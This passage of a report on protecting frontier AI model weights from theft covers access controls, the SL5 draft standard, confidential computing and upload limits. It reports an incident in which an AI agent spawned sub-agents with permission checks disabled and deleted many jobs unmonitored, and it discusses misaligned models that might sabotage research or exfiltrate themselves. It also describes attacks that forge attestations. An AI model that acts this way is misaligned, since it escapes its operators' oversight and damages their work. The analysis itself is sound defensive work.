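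Classified systems also benefit from conditions that a commercial lab mostly lacks. Their users hold security clearances and face prison for leaking. The networks are separate from the internet, and new software arrives through controlled transfers. A lab could run a training cluster this way, but research would be slower, and its engineers currently expect to install new code within hours. The labs' clusters are also larger. Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centres can dwarf the most powerful traditional supercomputers, and a fleet of a million accelerators would be more than twenty times the size of El Capitan.

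Accredited boundaries have not always held. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, removed a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency's classified networks. The known successes are difficult to evaluate because governments have good reasons not to disclose the theft of secrets. If there is no public report that simulation data was stolen from a weapons laboratory, that is weak evidence that nobody has taken any.

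The precedent is most useful for a training cluster at one site, with a small group of vetted users and no internet connection. It is much less useful for public serving, because a classified cloud serves users the government has already approved, while a commercial model serves millions of strangers, some of whom may be working for the attacker.

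## Limiting the copies, sites and people that touch the weights

A lab can't take many accelerators out of its enclave, because they need the weights to do useful work. It has more choice about how many copies of the weights it keeps, how many sites hold them and how many people can read them. Reducing these numbers barely shortens the list of equipment to secure, but it leaves attackers fewer ways to reach the weights. Operators of classified clusters care more about those routes than about the number of machines.

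### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

In 2024 RAND advised labs to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people to read them, and harden the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. The advice draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies.

A hardened interface lets someone use the model but has no command that returns the weights. An interpretability researcher, for example, might request the activations of one layer instead of opening the whole file. RAND assumes that most work with a model doesn't need free access to all its weights. The model's architecture is harder to confine, because more people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

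RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks apparently began with copies shared with outsiders. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Two cases are limited evidence, but they favour centralising copies, since a stronger firewall at either company would not have helped.

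A more recent incident shows how an interface can limit the damage from a breach. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a software flaw to get an access key. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of a 186-page document, the key let them use several models, including one called Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights, so they could not keep running the models afterward.

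Labs have been slow to follow the advice on copies. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she expected labs to end this. She guessed that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few doing some SL4 work and others much further behind. She co-leads the group that wrote the SL5 Standard and was arguing for more security, but she also works closely with the labs.

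### Who can read the weights at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Other labs may be stricter or laxer.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists further controls. Only company-managed, approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Requests from an unapproved network location should fail even if they use stolen valid credentials. Other controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter, which is the closest match to RAND's advice on centralising copies.

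The list omits how many people may request access and how often the second person refuses. An assessor would want both figures, because two-person approval gives little protection if several hundred employees can ask and their colleagues always agree. Anthropic has also withheld some details for safety reasons. In the August report it redacted caveats on six of the ten main controls without identifying the six, according to rud.is. This makes sense if the caveats describe weaknesses, but outsiders then can't judge how well the controls work.

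Two-person approval also covers only people who ask for the weights. A training job reads them on thousands of servers without anyone approving each read, so an intruder who controls the job scheduler doesn't need approval. Anthropic allows only pre-approved software on employees' devices, but its published description of that control doesn't include the servers that hold the weights.

AI agents complicate this further because they act with an employee's permissions. rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only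 its own jobs but has no records to confirm this. It thinks new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

### The insiders Anthropic excludes

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, so its ASL-3 is on a different scale from RAND's SL3 and CMMC Level 3. It first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and promised that the weights would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The promise excluded some attackers, including state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

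On 14 May, Anthropic also narrowed the set of insiders the promise covered. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

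Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" makes the revision look larger, because it depends on access and not on skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The promise therefore covers an accountant who tries to steal the weights, but not a researcher whose job allows them to request access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as other attackers, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point.

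Anthropic can reasonably say it was honest about what it could achieve. The two-person rule still applies to researchers with access, and excluding an attacker from the promise doesn't remove the controls that might stop them. But in the month the promise took effect, Anthropic excluded the people a contractor would list first as enclave users.

Anthropic replaced the framework in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. The company now argues that a developer that pauses to build stronger protections may leave the lead to less careful ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

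Concern about insiders who already have access comes mainly from industry. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers be required to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access, "up to and including the company's CEO", could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would also expect security roughly at RAND's SL4. It says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

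Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This could catch a researcher who copies weights, though perhaps only after the copy has left. The company will publicly grade itself on these goals, but they are not firm commitments. Its August risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws.

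### The SL5 Standard's two networks

The SL5 Standard, a proposal that no lab has to follow, goes much further than any control Anthropic describes. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. The group is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank whose *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a collaboration of labs, chip providers, data centre operators and security specialists. The group aims to give US labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

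Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but note that this doesn't imply their endorsement. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

The design puts one network inside another, a little like a CMMC Level 3 enclave inside a Level 2 one. The outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers use it for development, training and running models internally. It can link several sites, including offices in San Francisco, over encrypted connections.

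The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. All training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on "covered models", the ones a lab decides need SL5 protection, happens there. Everything else, including work on less dangerous models, stays outside.

The outer network exists to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights. In her talk, Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret may be a few lines of code, which makes it much harder to protect than the weights. A cap on outgoing data, covered in a later section, can stop a terabyte from leaving but not something that short. The draft therefore cuts off the whole research network as well as the machines with weights.

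Thiergart and colleagues describe Weight Enclaves as air-gapped but also include managed interfaces for bringing in code and querying the models. Under CMMC's definitions, a Weight Enclave would be logically rather than physically separate from the outer network, so its security depends on those interfaces.

Before a program can run in a Weight Enclave, the lab must test it, sign it cryptographically and add it to an approved list. The machines block everything else. This closes the gap that two-person approval leaves open, because an intruder who controls the scheduler could start only programs that the lab has already signed. The intruder might still combine approved operations into something harmful, and according to the paper, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

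The rule would slow researchers down. The draft bans interactive coding environments in Weight Enclaves, and interpretability researchers often work by writing a few lines of code, checking the result and revising them. If testing and signing took an hour, a researcher could try about eight variations one after another in a working day. They could develop a method on a less dangerous model outside the enclave and run only the final version on the covered model, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

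Experiments that the AI models write and run themselves would also stay outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The paper treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, since the model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. The paper says defences against states would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at one.

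Labs would still need outside data and code. The draft requires all external data to wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening has checked it for poisoned training examples and other attacks. Human reviewers decide what to do with suspicious items. According to the draft, the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, which leaves the air gap with a weak point that a lab can't remove.

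### Five tiers of staff

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

| Level | Extra vetting | What the employee agrees to |
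|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | None | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Also to follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

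At least one SenL-5 custodian must help approve any operation on the weights. A lab can enforce two-person approval with ordinary software or by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people. Splitting the key is stronger because an administrator who tampers with the approval software still has at most part of the key.

The tiers are hard to reconcile with the building rules. Every place with access to the SL5 Network must be a Red Zone, a space built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive rooms. Red Zones have no wireless devices and no windows, unless safety codes require windows. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

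Taken literally, these rules mean that a researcher working at a terminal on the outer network needs either the highest clearance or a constant escort. A lab with 500 such researchers would have to vet nearly all of them as if they were custodians of the weights, and the middle tiers would serve little purpose. The SL5 Task Force (2026) may be easing this problem in a working copy, updated on 4 June and still numbered 0.1, that ties vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller area.

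Companies also probably can't vet people well enough themselves, because private investigators can't search government intelligence files. The June text therefore offers labs a choice between a formal partnership, in which the government investigates staff, and the five-level scheme. The partnership gives more assurance but may need new laws. Thiergart has argued that US clearance processes are too slow for AI companies and that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens. If so, a lab that required clearances would lose many of the people who build its models.

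### One site for each copy

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. A lab may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer above the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media. Delivering a finished model this way is easy, because a courier can carry it on a single drive.

Training is much harder to fit to the rule, because under the draft, separate sites could not exchange gradients over a network while training a covered model. Google reported training Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Power limits make training across sites harder to avoid as clusters grow.

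An operator could instead join the sites with an encrypted link and treat them as one Weight Enclave, but a link fast enough for ordinary training across sites is also fast enough for an intruder to steal the weights. The gradients for a trillion weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits, as much as the weights themselves. If the sites exchange a full set every 20 seconds, the link has to carry 100 GB per second. An intruder who controlled one end could use it to send out the whole model in 20 seconds.

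Methods that exchange data less often would help. Sites can train separately for hundreds of steps and then combine their results, but with a daily courier and 20-second steps, they would train separately for 4,320 steps. The two copies of the weights might then differ so much that combining them would waste much of the work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients on physical media once a day.

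The main drawback of staying on one site is that training takes longer. Suppose a lab has three sites with 100,000 accelerators each and plans a 90-day run on all of them. On one site the run would take 270 days, assuming training scales perfectly across all three. The other two sites could serve customers, run experiments or train smaller models, so their hardware would not sit idle. But the run would take six months longer, which is a long delay in an industry that now releases new models every few weeks.

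A lab could also build a larger site. The draft seems to allow for a campus, because it sets rules for Weight Enclave traffic between buildings. Even if encrypted, this traffic must run through a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit or cables with alarms. A company can do that between its own neighbouring buildings, but hardly over the hundreds of kilometres between cities.

The paper lists links between Weight Enclaves as one of three open questions with major consequences for the design. It leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. It does accept such connections for the outer network, with at least two devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Presumably the two cases are treated differently because a broken link on the outer network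 would expose research, while a broken link between Weight Enclaves could expose the model itself. According to the paper, new evidence could change the requirement.

NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres identifies the same danger but doesn't forbid training across sites. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST acknowledges that such training makes efficient use of resources. Its draft lists man-in-the-middle attacks as well as interception. An attacker between the two sites could alter gradients and quietly damage the model, so even a lab that didn't fear theft would have to authenticate the data as well as encrypt it.

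Labs need an answer soon because they would have to build the shielding and secure perimeter into a data centre from the start, and a site that opens in 2028 is probably already in planning.

### Weights in partners' clouds

Customers want to use a model through their existing cloud provider, in a region near them. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, which needed its ASL-3 protections, directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Some outside partners evidently hold model weights on their machines, since Anthropic requires partners to control approval for "model deployments", though selling a model through a cloud doesn't by itself prove that the cloud company holds the weights.

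Each partner adds administrators, buildings and a management network through which someone could reach the weights. In its August report, Anthropic expected this attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven, according to rud.is.

Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. It is less clear whether Anthropic's promise about theft covers a partner's staff. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that it does, because employees of Amazon or Google are not Anthropic's "insiders", so the exclusion for sophisticated insiders can't apply to them.

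The post addresses the 2025 policy, but the February 2026 wording is no clearer, since it excludes "insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights" without specifying who employs them. If the exclusion covers a partner's administrators, Anthropic hasn't promised to protect the weights from a large group of people whom it didn't hire and may not be able to vet. If it doesn't, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from the people who run the servers its model is on, which would be difficult without hardware that shuts them out.

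CMMC avoids the ambiguity over who counts as an insider, because its scope depends on where the information goes. The rules cover any provider that holds CUI, whoever employs its staff, and the responsibility matrix records which requirements the provider meets. NIST's draft similarly treats security in shared data centres as the joint responsibility of operators, users and model owners, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft's discussion of measures puts more weight on the operators.

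CMMC's rule is clearer but not necessarily safer, since a provider can comply and still be unable to stop a state attacker. Anthropic at least names the attackers it doesn't expect to stop. A lab could usefully combine the two approaches by giving each partner a responsibility matrix and stating which of the partner's staff the lab's promise covers.

The SL5 draft rules out ordinary partner clouds because the SL5 Network has no public-facing systems and any site that joins it must meet the same building and staffing rules. Visiting vendors need an escort. Thiergart and colleagues accept these limits because they mainly consider a lab whose models are worth more for its own research than for sale. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a lab could keep offering inference at SL5.

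A lab can offer a closed service to a small group of government customers. Anthropic provides special versions of Claude in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a clearance and works on an accredited network. But Anthropic doesn't currently monitor how these customers use the models, so a lab that puts weights in a customer's protected network may have to give up some oversight.

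A lab that serves the public could keep its most dangerous model inside Weight Enclaves and sell a weaker one through partners. This protects the dangerous model only if the two have different weights. In 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities, then released Fable 5 to the public with stronger filters. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights. If so, the invitations limit who can use the model without those filters, but a thief who copied Fable 5 from any server would also have Mythos 5.

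## Moving the boundary into the accelerator

A lab that keeps fewer copies of its weights still has to trust whoever runs the servers that hold them. Alternatively, it can make the weights readable only inside the chips that use them. Storage systems, network equipment and administrators would then handle only encrypted data, so a thief who stole a disk or an administrator's password would not get the model.

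Encrypting disks and network links doesn't protect model weights in use, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The decrypted weights then sit in memory, where the operating system and its administrators can normally read them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models. The practical option is confidential computing, which runs the calculations inside a trusted execution environment.

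### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could serve a model on a cloud company's machines without letting the cloud company read the weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security firm. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the server's operating system, and works in six steps:

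1. The lab encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. Untrusted software on the server starts a program inside a trusted execution environment. The program can communicate only through one channel, which the untrusted software relays.
3. The hardware computes hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the program and the system software beneath it. It signs them together with a public key that the program has just generated. The signed document is the attestation.
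4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved code. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back. The untrusted software passes this message along but can't open it.
5. The program copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads the model.
6. Customers' requests arrive and answers leave through the same channel. Customers can encrypt their requests so that only the program can read them.

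In the simplest version of step 5, the accelerator obtains the key itself, and the server's main processor (CPU) only passes along encrypted data. Nvidia's current products need a second trusted execution environment on the CPU, where a program decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them across. The weights are therefore readable in two places on each server, although the hardware is meant to keep administrators out of both.

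The lab also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the lab's cloud administrator account can give themselves permission to decrypt by editing one rule. Running the service on the lab's own machine avoids that risk, but the lab then has to build the service securely and connect to it over an outside network. The lab can also run the service inside the trusted execution environment so that the key never leaves it. This is hard to engineer because some of these environments have no permanent storage, but RAND's 2024 report effectively requires it at SL4 and SL5. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

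Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program with a bug that leaks weights will pass the check every time if its hash is on the approved list. The lab and the cloud company should therefore both be able to read the source code and build identical files from it. The lab also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, pass the check, get the key and then exploit the flaw.

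### Which chips can do it

In 2023, Nvidia's H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing. The next generation, Blackwell, added NVLink encryption, so a group of accelerators can share one model without exposing it on the links between them.

Other makers were behind Nvidia as of early 2026. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* surveyed public documentation and found on-chip support for confidential computing only in Nvidia's products. Google's TPUs can check their own firmware at start-up but don't encrypt their memory, and a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that the chips lacked confidential computing. Amazon's Trainium was in a similar position. AMD's Instinct accelerators can join a trusted execution environment on the CPU but have none of their own.

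This matters because Anthropic trains and serves its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. For accelerators without native support, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the hardware lets only the CPU's protected program access the accelerator. They say it isn't completely secure, partly because data travels between the two chips unencrypted. A lab could restrict its most valuable model to Nvidia hardware, but much of its fleet would then be unavailable for that model.

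The size of the protected group matters as much as the accelerator's brand. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a customer can have a protected group of one, two, four or eight accelerators on Nvidia's B300 servers. For Vera Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia says that confidential computing covers the full rack of 72 accelerators. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin the first rack-scale system to protect the CPUs, the accelerators and the links between them. These claims about Vera Rubin describe its design, and the published measurements below come from earlier chips.

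### The cost of serving

Two groups, both at companies in the confidential computing business, have measured the technology's overhead on Blackwell hardware. Both published some unfavorable results.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares workloads run with and without protection on one server with eight B200 accelerators, using the same accelerators and disks for both runs. Asad and Grunseid restarted the machine between runs because leftover programs had once made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. With protection on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four accelerators and about 3% slower on eight. The slowdown grows with the number of accelerators because more data crosses the encrypted links.

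Those figures are for well-configured software. On a single accelerator, a popular serving program as shipped lost 35% to 39%, but the same kind of workload lost less than 1% after the researchers changed the program's settings and patched it. The calculations run at full speed, but each message between the CPU and the accelerator takes at least 12 microseconds longer. A program that sends 181 small instructions separately for each round of output incurs that delay 181 times, and bundling them reduces this to about once.

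Yin and Wang found losses of 13% to 27% on a B300 server. They also traced the loss to data transfer between the CPU and the accelerator, which slowed from about 55 GB per second to 11 in a simple test. vLLM, another widely used serving program, normally saves time by copying results while it prepares the next step. With protection on, those copies have to run one after another, so the technique slows the program down.

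Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss, and a short patch recovered up to 92% in some runs. A 20% loss would fall to about 9% with the setting and, at best, to under 2% with the patch, which is close to the B200 results. However, most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and the researchers had to return the hardware before they could repeat the best one. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a faster chip's time. Future accelerators could lose more unless the software improves.

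At the earlier assumption of $3 per accelerator-hour, a 3% loss across 100,000 accelerators is worth about $79 million a year, and a 20% loss about $530 million. A lab with good engineers therefore has a strong financial reason to do the tuning. Most of the work is done once, but the tuning has to be updated for new software versions.

Protection also slows loading. With the default method, an open model of about 120 billion weights took 287 seconds to load on protected hardware. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels at once. This helps a lab that restarts servers often, though neither group measured how much time attestation adds.

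The evidence for serving is fairly strong because the tests cover the scale that serving needs. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, with room left for customers' conversations. So a lab could run one copy per server and would rarely need to send weights between protected groups.

The weakest part is the NVLink switches that connect the accelerators. On a B300 server, the cloud provider's software controls these switches and decides which accelerators can reach each other. A customer can verify the accelerators by attestation but can't yet verify that software or the routes it has set. Encryption on the links should still hide the data, but the customer has to trust the provider to keep different customers' accelerators separate.

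### Training is harder to protect

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models of just over 40 billion weights on the same eight accelerators. Protection reduced training throughput by 10% to 13%, and encrypting the traffic between accelerators caused all of the loss. With the same loss, a 90-day training run would take about 10 to 13 days longer.

The loss would probably be larger at full scale. Including activations, the trillion-weight model needs roughly 50 TB of memory without memory-saving techniques. One Vera Rubin rack has about 21 TB, so the model would need three racks even if rack-wide protection works as Nvidia describes. The weights and gradients would have to cross the ordinary network between racks, which neither group included in its tests.

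Problems seem likely there because network cards normally copy data straight out of an accelerator's memory, and protected memory is designed to stop other devices from doing that. If the data had to go through the CPU instead, each accelerator would send about 11 GB per second by the simple route and perhaps 34 to 40 at best, compared with about 50 on a typical link between servers. Connections that would let outside devices join the protected environment are in development, but neither study tested them.

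Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Nvidia's profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, turns off most of its tracing in protected mode because its records could reveal what is in memory. Protected mode also restricts precise timers on the chip for the same reason. This matters little for a serving program that rarely changes, but engineers need that information to work out why a large training run has slowed down.

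Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design but mention two ways to handle it. A lab could train inside trusted execution environments from the start, so that nobody, including its own staff, ever has readable weights. Or it could train on ordinary servers with stronger security, encrypt the finished weights, and destroy every readable copy. The second option is feasible today, but it leaves the weights exposed throughout training, and interpretability researchers would have to give up their readable copies afterwards.

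Confidential serving therefore helps most with copies of the weights in partners' data centres, which the lab doesn't control. A thief could still attack the training cluster, where the same weights would be readable.

### What the hardware leaves open

RAND's report sets three conditions for this technology at SL4. The environment must resist physical attacks, create the key and keep it inside, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. A lab can meet the second condition with current hardware and careful engineering, but the first and third are harder.

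Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps between current accelerators and what SL5 would require. One is dependence on the host processor. Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and check its code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an Nvidia chip. Under the SL5 draft, accelerators would enforce these protections themselves. Before decrypting any data, the accelerator would block the host's access to the memory involved, and it would encrypt the results before restoring access. The host could not override this even with full administrator rights.

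Physical attacks are another gap, because commercial makers exclude them from the protection they promise. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory, but Yin and Wang say that Nvidia's chips protect the memory with access controls and do not encrypt the data in it. Leaving the data unencrypted lets calculations run at full speed, but it also means that someone who physically tapped the memory could read the weights. Tapping it would be difficult, because high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the chip and has no socket for a probe. The draft calls for sensors that detect tampering and can erase the data.

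Ordinary server memory does have sockets, and in autumn 2025 several academic groups published attacks that place a small device between a server's CPU and its memory modules. One of them, TEE.fail, used a device built for less than $1,000 to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a key service that trusts the attestation would send that machine the key to the weights. TEE.fail also used forged evidence to pass off unprotected Nvidia accelerators as protected, which shows why an accelerator's dependence on the CPU matters.

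Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop an attacker with physical access to the server, and advised customers to secure the building. That is reasonable advice for a lab with its own guarded data centre, but less helpful for a lab that uses a partner's data centre and wants protection from the partner's technicians, who already have access to the building.

Other attacks need no physical access. Researchers have demonstrated several against AMD's version of the technology. Chip makers usually respond to such attacks with software or firmware updates. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attacker corrupted a model in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. This damages the model without revealing it. Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory.

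Side channels, indirect clues that reveal something about protected data, such as the time a transfer takes, are harder to assess. According to elsiejang1, the H100 leaves some control messages unencrypted, and the timing of its memory transfers could leak information. Stealing a terabyte of weights this way would take impractically long, but the key that decrypts them may be only 32 bytes. Even a slow leak could therefore be enough if it exposed the key and the attacker already had the encrypted file.

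### Ascend-CC and the order of operations

An attacker can still misuse approved code. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs that multiply, add or copy tables of numbers. Even if the lab signs every program, an intruder who controls the host may be able to choose the order in which they run and the data they work on. For example, the intruder could take a program that normally copies the model's answer to an output area and use it to copy out a table of weights.

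Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, as a promising answer. Its main difference from Nvidia's approach is that it doesn't require trusting the CPU. Data and weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. The accelerator also controls which memory the host can reach. This is the simplest version of step 5 in the serving design.

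In Ascend-CC, firmware on the accelerator also compares the sequence of tasks with one that the model's owner has approved. The check fails if the host adds, removes or rearranges tasks, so the intruder's extra copying step in the example would make it fail.

This suits serving, where the accelerator performs nearly the same sequence for every word it produces. It suits research much less, because researchers change the sequence whenever they try something new, and someone would have to approve each version. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether such checks can work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. American labs are unlikely to buy Huawei's chips, so the design would be useful mainly as a model for other chipmakers.

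A lab that can't wait for new chips could combine many small programs into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but the lab has to do more engineering and repeat the verification whenever it changes the code. Hardware features take years to develop, so the SL5 draft calls for labs to approach chip makers while a chip's design can still be changed.

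### Encrypted weights under the CMMC categories

If weights were CUI, confidential computing would not remove any servers from a CMMC assessment. In November 2025, the Department of War added to its published answers that encrypted CUI "retains the control designation given to the plain text counterpart". Snodgrass wrote at the time that people had been asking for this in writing for years.

A host server that handles only encrypted weights therefore remains a CUI Asset. The exception for company routers that carry encrypted CUI would not help the lab, because it covers only data in transit, and a server keeps the weights in memory or on disk.

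Applied to the cluster classified earlier, the hardware changes who can read the weights but none of the categories:

| Asset | CMMC category, with or without the hardware | Could its administrators get readable weights without it? | And with it, if it works as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and host servers | CUI Asset | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint storage | CUI Asset | Yes, unless the lab keeps the keys elsewhere | No |
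| Switches inside the boundary | CUI Asset | Yes, by recording traffic | No |
| Job scheduler | Security Protection Asset | Yes, by starting a program that copies them | No, because unapproved code gets no key |
| Management controllers | Security Protection Asset | Yes, by installing altered firmware | No |
| Key service | Security Protection Asset | Not needed for unencrypted weights | Yes, if they can change its rules |
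| System that builds the protected program | Security Protection Asset | Yes, by adding code that copies them | Yes, if nobody notices the change |

The scope may even grow slightly, because a lab that uses confidential computing needs a key service and a way to check attestations, and both protect the weights.

The department's rule makes sense because an attacker can steal encrypted files now and decrypt them later, for example with a stolen key or through a future weakness in the encryption. A drawing of a missile part may be worth protecting for thirty years. Weights usually lose their commercial value within a year or two, when a better model replaces them, although an old model with dangerous abilities could remain dangerous. The rule also saves an assessor from judging whether a particular chip's protections work, which the attacks of 2025 suggest would be difficult.

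The SL5 draft's principle that the boundary follows readable weights gives a different result. The cloud company's network and checkpoint storage that has no keys can be outside the boundary. The 25,000 host servers in the earlier example stay inside as long as the weights pass through their CPUs in readable form. With a design like Ascend-CC, only the accelerators and the systems that control the keys and approve the code would need to be inside.

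The larger change is that a thief has fewer people to target. Suppose 300 employees and contractors have administrator rights on the servers, and six people can change the key service's rules or approve code for the protected environment. The hardware cuts the number of people a thief could bribe or deceive to get in from 300 to six, and the thief would need two of those six if every change requires a second person's approval.

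## Limiting how much data can leave

Confidential computing protects weights least during training, and researchers have already broken parts of it, so a lab can also plan for an intruder who gets into the enclave and can read the weights. The intruder would still have to copy them out. The trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, while a typical answer takes up a few thousand bytes, so the connection out of the enclave can be fast enough for the answers but far too slow for the model.

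Ryan Greenblatt made the case for limiting uploads in early 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are large enough that slowing the network can protect them, unlike most files that spies want, such as emails or source code. The limit also works whatever method the intruder uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network.

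### A limit in hardware

The SL5 Standard requires an outbound bandwidth cap on every Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it works "even if attempts go undetected". The draft leaves the rate to the lab, because the right rate depends on the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects. A software limit would be cheaper, but an intruder with administrator rights could raise it. The hardware can be as simple as a link that physically can't exceed the cap.

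The cap applies only to outgoing data, so software, training text and customers' questions can come in at full speed. Greenblatt suggests that some cables could be physically one-way, so that data couldn't leave through the incoming lines, but is unsure how easy that would be.

The draft states that the cap assumes protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the lab needs other controls. A lab can make the assumption true to some extent by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so their traffic doesn't cross the boundary. It can also process the model's output inside and send out only what people need, for example by combining many results into one or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If the model writes several answers and picks the best, only the best has to leave. Greenblatt adds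 that the lab should keep the rest for possible inspection. A lab that monitors its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would have to run the monitor inside too.

In the draft's most radical suggestion, the protected model writes only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave writes the code and runs it.

### Limits in use

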